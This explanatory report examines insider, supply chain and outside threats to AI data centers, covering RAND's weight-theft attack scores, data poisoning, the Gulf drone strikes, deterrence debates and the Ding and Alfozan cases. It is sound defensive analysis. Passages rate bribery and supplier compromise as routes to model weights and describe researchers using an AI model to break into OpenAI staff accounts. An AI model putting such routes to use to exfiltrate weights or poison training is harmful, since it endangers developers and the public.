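# Insider threats, sabotage and supply chain risks to AI data centers, and the role of the FBI and intelligence agencies

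## What is in an AI data center, and who might want to rob or damage it?

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses specialized chips for training or running AI models, along with the power, cooling and network equipment those chips need. Training is the long computation that produces a model's weights, a huge file of numbers. Anyone who copies that file can run the model without paying for the training. A large site therefore gives an enemy two targets, the weights and machinery worth tens of billions of dollars.

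The campus near New Carlisle, Indiana, shows how large an AI data center can be. Amazon owns the chips there, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses them. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, an entry in the research group's database of AI data centers, puts the capital cost at $39.3 billion as of October 2026 and the power capacity of the computing equipment at 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. As an outside group, Epoch estimates the campus's figures from satellite images, permits and chip specifications. It estimates that about 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle's capacity could plausibly be anywhere from 740 to 1,450 megawatts.

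The numbers also go out of date quickly. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) described an $11 billion campus that November. Epoch AI's estimate for that autumn was $15.1 billion, and it has more than doubled since, as Amazon opened more buildings. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is larger than New Carlisle and is the largest site on Epoch AI's latest count, at 1,246 megawatts. It belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI.

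### From the grid to the chips

High-voltage lines bring electricity to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Switchgear, a set of switches and breakers, then directs the current and cuts it off when something fails. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that a big data center sometimes needs a new substation. Owners burn gas where the grid cannot deliver enough power soon enough. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a plan for Stargate Abilene, the Texas site of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, to use on-site gas turbines first and connect to the grid later. The turbines for Colossus 2 stand just over the state line in Mississippi, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* also lists a large battery facility. Diesel generators cover outages, and the plans for one of the Amazon sites that serve Anthropic include 238 of them.

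Inside the halls, power distribution units supply electricity to racks, which are steel cabinets a little over two meters tall. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. It draws over 100 kilowatts, while a rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws about 10. The GPUs sit in servers alongside ordinary processors and storage. Network switches connect the servers, and a smaller set of machines, which Epoch AI calls management nodes, runs the software that manages the others.

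All of that power ends up as heat, and at 100 kilowatts a rack, fans and air conditioning usually cannot carry it away. So most new AI sites pump liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to water, and chillers outside the building release it into the air. New Carlisle is an exception, since Amazon cools many of its sites directly with air. Computers also control the pumps, chillers, fire-suppression system and door locks. Engineers call these computers operational technology, and they get less attention than the servers. Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government (*Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*, 2026) that an attacker who compromised them could in effect shut down every computer in the building.

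About 3,000 workers from several organizations were on the Abilene site in July 2025, and Epoch says vetting them all is hard. Vetting means checking a person's background and foreign ties before, and sometimes after, giving them access. No federal rule requires it specifically for AI data centers, according to *Securing the Stack* (2026), a review of threats to these sites by the American Security Project, a think tank.

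A finished data center needs far fewer workers than one under construction, but not all of them work for the owner. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) warns that outside service firms often manage the infrastructure and connect to it remotely. Security guards may come from a contractor, and the engineers who work with the model may be at another company in another state. Colossus 2 is unusual because SpaceXAI owns the chips and Anthropic, a direct competitor, is among the users. When something goes wrong at a site like that, it may be unclear who was responsible for preventing it.

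### Why these sites are not ordinary data centers

Ordinary data centers also hold valuable things and break down, but AI data centers differ partly in how concentrated their capacity is. Epoch's database covers 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computing power capacity, and the five largest account for more than a quarter of it. A company that loses a modest server hall may be able to move its work elsewhere, but very few sites could take over a training run interrupted by the loss of a gigawatt campus.

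Idle time is also expensive. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs its owner $8.5 billion a year, or about $23 million a day. Based on the model's inputs, electricity makes up only about 7% of that, so the owner pays most of the cost even when the chips are idle.

Fast construction makes it harder to build security into AI data centers. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The sites are also hard to hide, because anyone with satellite images can pick out the rows of cooling equipment. Epoch thinks the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project fails for this reason.

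### Theft, tampering and disruption

Thieves may want a model's weights, the designs of chips and software, or research on which ideas work. Unlike sabotage, theft leaves the data center running. An employee can copy the weights to a private drive without removing the originals, so the owner may not notice.

Research can also leak from places other than data centers. In autumn 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco, according to The Western Journal's *Saudi National Caught by FBI Hiding Bug in Toilet Paper*, which relays a Justice Department release. The allegation is still untested in court, and OpenAI said it had no sign that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data.

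A model or machine that has been tampered with still runs, but it works incorrectly. Someone with access to the training data could slip in material that makes the finished model give bad advice on one subject and good advice on everything else, which researchers call data poisoning. *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that argues for protecting the AI sector, points out that only a handful of companies build the models that other industries' software depends on, so one corrupted model can cause faults in all the software that relies on it.

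Disruption means that a site stops operating. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* observes that losing cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster of chips offline. The cause can be as simple as a fire. In 2025, demonstrators in Nepal started a fire at a data center in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access across the country, though that was not an AI site.

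Sabotage covers deliberate damage, disruption and tampering, but not theft of information. The distinction matters because a defense against one may do little against the other. For example, encrypting a model's weights can help prevent their theft, but it doesn't protect the data center's electrical transformers from damage.

Britain's NPSA judges attacks that disrupt service less likely than attacks that acquire or degrade data. This seems right for a foreign state in peacetime, since a spy who goes unnoticed can come back for the next model. But the judgment covers data centers in general, and war can change it, as the Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's facilities in the Gulf in March 2026 showed.

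### Who might do it, and why

Foreign states have reasons to steal, corrupt or disable AI models. A government that is behind in AI can save years by copying a rival's model. If the rival's army and agencies rely on that model, the government also gains from corrupting it, or from switching it off in a crisis. Security firms have exposed intruders inside data centers, and the American Security Project says rival countries are the most likely and most capable of them. It also says that operators rarely report such intrusions because no rule requires them to, so outsiders can't tell how common they are.

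Competitors have a narrower interest. They want the weights, or research that would let them skip a year of failed experiments, and have little to gain from destroying a substation. Criminals want money, which they can get by selling what they steal or by holding a site's operations to ransom. An aggrieved employee may want revenge or need money, and already has a badge and a password. One person can also have several of these motives, and NPSA says that recruiting insiders has become an attractive option for hostile actors who want access to data centers.

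Violent opponents of AI are the newest group, and the evidence about them is thin. *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025), from the Soufan Center, a research group that studies extremism, found a growing number of online threats to sabotage data centers but no single ideology behind the hostility. People were angry about jobs, water and electricity, corporate power and particular billionaires. The center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) found that explicit and credible threats were still only a fraction of opponents' posts. Nearly all of the opposition is peaceful, and the law limits how far agencies may monitor it.

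Few offline cases are known. *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports on a study of two attacks in April 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Someone fired 13 shots at the front door of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data center, and left a note opposing data centers. Four days later, a man attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a Molotov cocktail, then went to the company's headquarters with kerosene. Prosecutors charged a man, who has pleaded not guilty. Nobody died in either attack, and the researchers found no link between the two and no wider campaign.

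Neither attack hit a data center. The American Security Project writes that protesters and anti-AI groups have launched homemade explosives at generators and other outdoor equipment, but the claim is hard to assess because it names no site. According to SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track Anti-Tech Extremism as AI Backlash Grows*, a regional intelligence center in Northern Virginia has also warned that anti-government extremists have done early planning against data centers.

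Two analyses suggest why this group could be hard to defend against even if it stays small. *Beyond Misuse*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that grievances against AI may not fit the ideological categories analysts are used to, so membership of a known group may be a poor warning sign. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* adds that as the main buildings become more secure, attackers may turn to the substations, water supplies and contractors around them.

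An attacker's route matters as much as the motive. NPSA's *Data Centre Security* lists weaknesses in ownership, physical security, people, suppliers and computer networks. Much of the debate comes down to a few terms:

- An insider is a person with authorized access, whether an employee, a contractor or a supplier's technician, who may misuse it willingly, under pressure or by mistake. NPSA's own definition is narrower and leaves out mistakes.
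- A supply chain attack does its harm through a product, component, program or service, before or while the victim uses it.
- An outside attack comes from someone with no authorized access, by hacking, break-in or physical strike.

Some writers now also count AI agents that hold credentials as insiders; here the word means people.

In a 2026 survey by AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, more than half of respondents named human threats as the biggest risk to their infrastructure. The survey counted internal and external threats together, so it is unclear how many respondents had insiders in mind.

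### The agencies

Detecting and stopping spying, recruitment and sabotage by foreign states is the work of counterintelligence. In the United States several agencies share it, or do work that borders on it:

- The FBI investigates federal crimes and threats to national security, and leads counterintelligence inside the country.
- The Director of National Intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies and coordinates what they collect and report.
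- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps to protect the government's most sensitive computer systems.
- The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees security at cleared contractors and investigates people for security clearances.
- The Department of Homeland Security helps the owners of essential systems to guard against physical and digital threats, mainly through its cyber agency, CISA.

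A cleared contractor is a company that the government has approved to hold classified information. In return, the company accepts security duties, including running an insider threat program, which consists of the staff, rules and tools used to prevent, detect and handle misuse of access. A company that trains AI models does not take on these duties just because it owns something a foreign state would like to steal.

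Critical infrastructure is the other label that brings federal attention. It means systems that a government has named as essential, and it brings information sharing and sometimes legal duties. Under a 2001 US law, a system qualifies if its loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The government recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors. AI data centers are not a separate sector, although some fall under existing ones. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 on AI in national security, makes government help with security available to AI companies that want it.

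## How do insider and supply chain threats differ from outside attacks?

An outside attacker has to get past a fence, a firewall or an air defense system, while an insider can walk in with a badge. Someone who tampers with a part or a program may never go near the site, because the customer buys the tampered product and installs it. Most of the other differences follow from this difference in access. The table describes typical cases, and some real cases don't fit it well.

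| | Outside attack | Insider | Supply chain attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access at the start | None | Authorized, sometimes to the most sensitive systems | None at the site, but access to a product or service the site will use |
| When the attacker prepares the harm | Days to years ahead, usually away from the site | After hiring or recruitment, often during ordinary work | Before delivery or before a software update, possibly years ahead |
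| Defenses it passes | Has to break or evade guards, fences and firewalls | Walks through most of them legitimately | Arrives as a trusted delivery |
| Traces it leaves | Network traffic, malicious software, camera footage, debris | Login and door records, copied files, behavior that colleagues notice | Test results, shipping papers, software build records, the part itself |
| Who holds the traces | The site's owner, network and security firms, sometimes intelligence agencies | The employer | Vendors, shippers and whoever has the part |
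| How easily investigators can attribute it | Easily for a drone strike, slowly for hacking | Often easily to a person, with difficulty to a sponsor | With difficulty, since a defect and a deliberate fault can look alike |
| Recovery | Hours if only software fails, over seven months so far in the Gulf | Anything from hours to months, plus a check of everything the person could touch | Long if the same part is all over the site and replacements are scarce |

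For anyone trying to warn of an attack, the most important difference is timing. A foreign military or hacking group usually prepares abroad, where intelligence agencies are already looking. An employee may join with honest intentions, pass every check and turn against the company three years later after a quarrel or an offer of money, so a clean background check at hiring becomes less reliable over time. Suppliers' parts can be tampered with before the data center is built, and fast construction leaves buyers little time to inspect them on arrival.

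Fences and firewalls keep out unauthorized people, but they do little to stop an employee who already has access or a tampered pump that arrives in an expected delivery. The controls that still help are designed for the possibility that a trusted person or product is harmful, such as limits on what one employee can do alone and tests on equipment before it goes into service.

Attacks are also harder to attribute when they don't involve a military strike. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a model of national AI power by researchers from the University of Maryland and Sandia, a US government laboratory. Cyber intrusions, attacks on cooling and power controls, and disrupted supplies can all reduce a rival's computing capacity while leaving less evidence of who was responsible.

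Recovery time is the least useful way to distinguish insider, supply chain and outside attacks, because it depends more on what was damaged than on who did it. When a gateway on the US East Coast failed in 2025, Amazon's cloud division announced a fix about three hours after first reporting the problem, according to Varghese in *AWS restores cloud operations after major US East Coast disruption*. No equipment had to be replaced. An employee who wipes a configuration file might cause an outage of similar length, but one who wrecks a transformer leaves the owner waiting for a replacement, as a drone strike would. A 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI identified long waits for such equipment as a main concern. A tampered part adds further delay because the owner can't trust the spares.

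### Who holds the evidence?

People who want the FBI and the intelligence agencies to do more for AI companies often argue that evidence of each kind of threat is held in a different place. Signs of an outside attack frequently reach network defenders or an intelligence agency, while evidence about an insider is in the employer's records and evidence about a supplied part is with the vendor and the shipper. If they are right, even an excellent agency could miss insider and supply chain threats.

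The claim is mostly right, but it rests on how access works rather than on counts of cases. Hackers tend to reuse tools and servers, so a security firm that catches them at one company can warn others. The NSA can intercept messages abroad without an American data center's help. But no agency routinely sees a private company's door records or a factory's test results.

Plenty of evidence about outside attacks also stays with the victim, and the American Security Project complains that data center operators rarely report intrusions. A hacker who logs in with a stolen password leaves traces in the same login records as the employee who owns it. But a foreign intelligence service that recruits an employee has to contact him and usually pay him, and an agency may notice the messages or the money when the employer has noticed nothing.

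In insider and supply chain attacks, companies hold most of the evidence of the act itself, while the FBI and intelligence agencies are more likely to hold evidence of any foreign state behind it. The agencies have almost nothing to find when an aggrieved employee acts without a sponsor.

### RAND's framework

The usual framework for comparing these routes comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the work of a nonprofit research organization. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists, and looked for real cases of each method. They ended up with 38 "attack vectors", or ways for a thief to get closer to a model's weights. They also sorted attackers into five classes:

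- Amateurs have up to $1,000 and several days.
- Lone professionals have up to $10,000 and several weeks.
- Criminal groups have about ten experienced people, several months and up to $1 million. Insiders are in this class too. They have far less money and skill but much better access, and RAND judged that a robust defense against them takes a similar investment.
- Standard state operations have about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million. The most capable countries can run more than 100 of these a year.
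- Top-priority state operations have about 1,000 people, years of work and up to $1 billion.

The experts estimated how likely each method would be to succeed in a single operation. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. Eight of the 38 methods belong to RAND's groups for human intelligence and supply chain attacks. The last row shows an armed break-in for comparison.

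| Method | Criminal groups and insiders | Standard state operations | Top-priority state operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Leverage over the organization | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Access the organization approves | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Services and equipment the organization uses | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Outside code and infrastructure in its software | 4 | 5 | 5 |
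| Vendors with access to information | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Amateurs score 1 on every row. Lone professionals score 2 on equipment and outside code. RAND lists a ninth method, deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain, under AI-specific attacks and gives it the same scores as equipment. A deliberate backdoor in an access-control product is arguably a tenth, but even top-priority state operations score only 2 on it.

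By these scores, a standard state operation has a better than 80% chance of succeeding through a supplier's product and a 20 to 40% chance through an armed break-in. But the scores assume an average technology company with basic protections, and a leading AI company ought to do better. An attempt also counts as a success if it helps the thief get closer to the weights, even if it isn't enough to steal them. Each score describes the most capable attacker in its class, so the 4 for bribery doesn't mean that an ordinary disgruntled employee would succeed more than half the time.

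The experts disagreed much more about the human and supply chain routes than about hacking, and only two of the 32 specialized in insider threats. But they generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk and deserve significant effort. I put more weight on that agreement than on any single score.

RAND pairs the five classes of attacker with five security levels, each describing a system that can probably stop the matching class. Level 2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Level 3 is the first to require an insider threat program. It also requires giving fewer people access to the weights and securing the whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. Some experts wanted to cut the number of authorized people to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach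 level 5, and that getting there would probably take help from the national security community.

The framework covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It excludes data poisoning and a contractor disabling the chillers, so its scores can't be used to estimate how likely sabotage is. RAND has since extended the approach to the research ideas behind a model. Its follow-up report has 44 attack vectors and five "insight security levels", but also covers only the protection of secrets, not disruption to a site's operations.

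### The drone strikes in the Gulf

The clearest outside attack on data centers so far came on March 1, 2026, in the opening days of the US-Israeli war with Iran. Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone came down near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon initially reported structural damage, lost power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026). These sites provided general cloud services to banks and other businesses, but AI training campuses need the same kinds of power and cooling equipment.

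Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, groups of data centers that can back one another up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this backup failed in the UAE because the strikes knocked out two of the three zones at once, and many customers had planned for a local failure such as a fire. In April, Amazon's Bahrain region lost a second zone and went entirely offline.

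Recovery has gone worse than Amazon expected. At the end of April, the company predicted several more months of disruption, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that by September 15, Amazon had admitted it could not restore data that customers kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Most customers had moved their work elsewhere by then. Amazon has promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

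Identifying the attacker took little investigation. According to Brookings, Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the Bahrain site for supporting US military and intelligence operations. But even with an attack this visible, Amazon, the owner, decided when outsiders learned what had been damaged. The Stack reports that Amazon confirmed the strikes nearly 36 hours after first reporting disruption, and declined to answer questions outside its status page.

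Iran's public threats have only sometimes predicted what it did next. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) notes that Iran's Revolutionary Guard published a list of 18 companies as potential targets in late March, shortly before the second Bahrain zone went down. Iran also threatened a $30 billion Stargate data center in the UAE but did not strike it.

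The UAE is considering spreading a planned five-gigawatt AI campus across the country and using underground and blast-resistant buildings, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Dispersal makes sense against drones, but it doesn't protect against a bad part used at every site, and more sites mean more technicians and guards to vet.

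### One month-long halt, three causes

If a gigawatt campus in the United States lost its cooling and stayed down for a month, the outage would cost the owner about $700 million before repairs, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $23 million a day. That cost would be the same whatever the cause, but the cause would greatly affect what an agency could have seen beforehand.

A foreign state that attacks a data center with drones needs many people to choose the target, move the drones within range and pass on orders. US intelligence agencies look for such activity constantly, so they might intercept an order or spot a shipment and warn the owner before anyone at the company notices anything odd. The warning could still be too vague to help, or the site might have no way to stop a drone.

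An employee leaves different evidence from an outside attacker. Suppose a cooling technician shuts down and damages the cooling system after a pay dispute. His supervisor already knows about the dispute, and door records show him in rooms where he had no work. The FBI knows nothing about him, because until then he has committed no crime and had no contact with a foreign government. If a foreign intelligence service were paying him, an agency might intercept their communications, but it would still need the company to explain what he could reach inside the building.

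The early signs of a faulty batch of pump controllers were in the factory's test results and perhaps in a few failures at other customers' sites, none of them alarming alone. An agency might have had worrying information about the manufacturer's owners, but without a list of the campus's parts, it couldn't have known whom to warn. After the halt, engineers could spend much of the month working out whether the fault was a mistake or sabotage, and they couldn't safely install spares from the same batch until they knew.

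The government can raise the issue of the drones itself. But the employer or the vendor usually has to report problems like those with the technician and the controllers first, and at the time neither had much reason to think a personnel problem or a failed test was a matter of national security.

### Where the categories blur

Insider threats and state attacks can overlap, as when a foreign government pays a technician to carry out an operation. RAND classes insiders with criminal groups, but its scores for bribery and extortion are highest for top-priority state operations. A state can also get its own person hired by a maintenance contractor. That person is an insider because he has authorized access, but he came in through a supplier, so the company whose cooling he can switch off may not be the one that checked his background.

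Some hacks also fit more than one category. Someone who breaks into a software vendor to reach its customers has attacked the vendor from outside and the customers through their supply chain. An outsider who steals an employee's password looks like an insider. RAND points out that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from people who impersonate them, which is a good reason to pay for those measures even at a company that trusts its staff.

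An attack's route is usually more useful to a data center's owner than its sponsor, because the route shows which control failed and where to look for evidence. The sponsor matters more to the government, since a foreign sponsor makes the case a counterintelligence matter. A company that looks only at the route may treat a bribed employee as a personnel problem and quietly fire him. The FBI then never hears about the person who paid the bribe, and that person is free to try another company.

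### Would rival states sabotage each other's AI projects?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that countries would have reason to stop a rival from building AI far more capable than people. The rival might use the AI to dominate them, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

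The three also think that rivals have the means to disrupt a bid for AI dominance. A state could begin with spying and move on to covert sabotage, with insiders tampering with training data or hackers degrading a training run. If that failed, it could attack power supplies or bomb the data centers. They conclude that each country should hesitate to start such a bid, since none could expect to finish it undisturbed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

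Critics such as Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubt that a rival would know when to act. Satellite images can show buildings and cooling units, but a decisive advance might be a better algorithm that needs no new building. A state could therefore miss the advance or attack over a false alarm. Defenders of the deterrence theory can answer that spies inside AI companies would detect some of what satellites miss, and that a government may hold back even if it only suspects that its rivals are watching. That answer has some force, given how highly RAND's experts rated bribery.

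The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weak. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas under this theory states would strike first, against a project that may be years from doing harm. The targeted country could well treat the bombing of a data center as the start of a war. Sabotage would also usually only delay the project, because a rich country can rebuild, disperse its sites and guard them better.

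The Gulf strikes support part of the theory by showing that a state will attack commercial data centers and that cheap drones can put them out of service for months. But Iran was already at war, and its stated reason for the Bahrain attack was the target's support for US forces rather than fear of superior AI. EnterpriseAM also reports that construction on more than $100 billion of major AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued since the strikes, despite some delays and sharply higher insurance costs.

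Covert sabotage makes deterrence harder, a problem that can't be tested with evidence from the Gulf. A threat deters only if the other side understands who is making it and why, and insiders and tampered parts appeal to a saboteur because they hide both. An owner who blames a ruined training run on bad luck will start again. The opposite error is more dangerous, because a government that already expects sabotage might mistake an ordinary defect for an attack and retaliate.

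The Maryland and Sandia model doesn't resolve the dispute. It describes two rival countries building up their own AI resources while degrading each other's, but according to Help Net Security, it is qualitative, with no numerical simulation, and the researchers left data poisoning and compromised chip supplies for later work. Even if the full theory is wrong, a state can recruit a technician or tamper with a shipment in peacetime, at far less risk than a missile strike, and keep the access until it has a use for it.

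## What have insiders done at AI companies and comparable sites?

The two most prominent insider cases at American AI companies involve taking information. A jury convicted a Google engineer of stealing trade secrets, and prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of secretly recording meetings. Officials presented both as national security matters, but no court has found that a foreign government directed either man. Most known sabotage has happened in other industries.

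### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. The job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware and software in Google's supercomputing data centers, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of that information to his personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. They resembled a set of plans for the kind of data center that produces model weights, but did not include any weights.

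By June 2022 Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Google did not know about either company. Prosecutors also said that while Ding was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as though he was at the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

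Google was slow to notice what Ding was doing. According to the 2024 indictment, it detected a further upload in early December 2023 and questioned him, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted the material. Google learned only at the end of that month, after he had resigned and 19 months after he began copying, that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing.

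Nobody has published a convincing figure for Google's loss. The company still has its designs, and Ding's lawyers say that Zhisuan is defunct. The court ordered him to pay just over $189,000 in restitution, but that amount doesn't measure what the secrets would have been worth to a competitor.

On January 29, 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. The theft counts stand, but in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts because the evidence didn't show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

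The dates probably mattered because Chhabria's order examined what Ding knew or intended while he was copying the files. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent program in late 2023, months after the copying in the charges had ended. In his application, he promised to help China match the world's best computing infrastructure. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

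On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, two years of supervised release and a $25,000 fine. The defense had asked for three months of home confinement. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding is appealing. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The government therefore still treats the case as a foreign-policy matter, even though it lost the espionage counts.

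### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. He had no authority to attend meetings in the executive conference room where the company later found a recorder, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). His alleged access to the room was unauthorized, but he was allowed in the building, which got him close to it.

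Prosecutors allege he hid the device behind a television around September 28, 2026. They also say he used an internal AI tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacity and people's calendars. The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device* reports that someone had used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask for help building a recorder.

OpenAI staff found the device on September 30 during a routine check, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays the Financial Times. The conference room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere had recorded Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). OpenAI then put a camera in the room. On October 5, the camera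 recorded him going in and looking behind the television. Security staff found a second, similar device that day in a bag he had left in another room. The company referred the matter to the FBI, which arrested him on October 9.

A physical search started this case, and the company did most of the early investigating. The search may have come late. The recorder had been in place for about two days when OpenAI found it, but prosecutors now say Alfozan recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September.

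The loss looks larger than it did in October, when OpenAI reported no sign of improper access to weights, code or customer data. In November, prosecutors said they had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings. Antena 3 reports that the recordings total more than 160 hours and include at least one meeting with representatives of a foreign government. Prosecutors also accuse him of photographing a confidential document that set out the terms of a deal with another company. None of this contradicts OpenAI's statement, because executives can discuss a great deal that isn't in the weights, code or customer data.

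Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. His lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions.

### Was there a spy behind the recorder?

The evidence of Alfozan's Saudi contacts is extensive, but prosecutors haven't connected it to the recording. He often exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to join a new AI venture, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal*. The filing doesn't say whether the royal told him to record anything. Prosecutors say he was also in touch with the Saudi communications minister and asked OpenAI's internal tool about the company's meetings with the minister's department and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company.

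Alfozan's travel plans added to the suspicion. He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for October 12, and prosecutors say the Saudi government booked the family's flights, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his entire bail. Judge Alex Tse asked whether the offer would hold even at $10 million and compared it to a blank check. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that Tse ordered him held without bail on October 19 as a flight risk.

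On November 24 the same judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that a week earlier prosecutors had said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. At the hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. Tse was not persuaded and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The trial is scheduled for January 20, 2027, but the defense plans to ask for a delay.

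The Saudi contacts could be innocent. An engineer considering a move home for a better job will talk to officials there, and a consulate may help a citizen in trouble. The recordings are harder to explain, but a person can spy on his employer for his own benefit. The investigation continued after the arrest, so more evidence may still come out.

When prosecutors announced the charge, FBI Director Kash Patel called protecting this technology one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities, and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, cited the case as a reason for a new federal task force. Both cases then narrowed in court, and neither Ding's nor Alfozan's is a proven case of state espionage. A government could still have been involved, because a careful intelligence service would leave prosecutors little evidence.

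### What OpenAI's staff had warned about

Some former OpenAI employees weren't surprised by the recorder. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. They said some staff came to believe management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

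They complained mainly about how much each employee could see. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have offered some protection, since an intruder had to know where to look, but AI agents can now search it quickly. Employees also kept much of the company's research documentation on GitHub and Slack, two widely used outside services. Three of the five added that staff often modified internal tools, such as the isolated environments for testing models, without anyone checking the changes for security problems.

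OpenAI disputes much of this account. It says its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the main repository doesn't contain model weights. It also says it has restricted access to sensitive research and now reviews internal tools regularly. A spokesperson said the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and foreign states, and that its recent actions "show that program doing its job". One of the sources confirmed the tighter restrictions. Another said that in August a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work.

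Anonymous former employees may have grievances, and companies rarely admit that their security was poor. An outside test gives the complaint about the repository some support. In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and then reached internal systems, including the main repository. The broad access that worried the staff also helped these outsiders.

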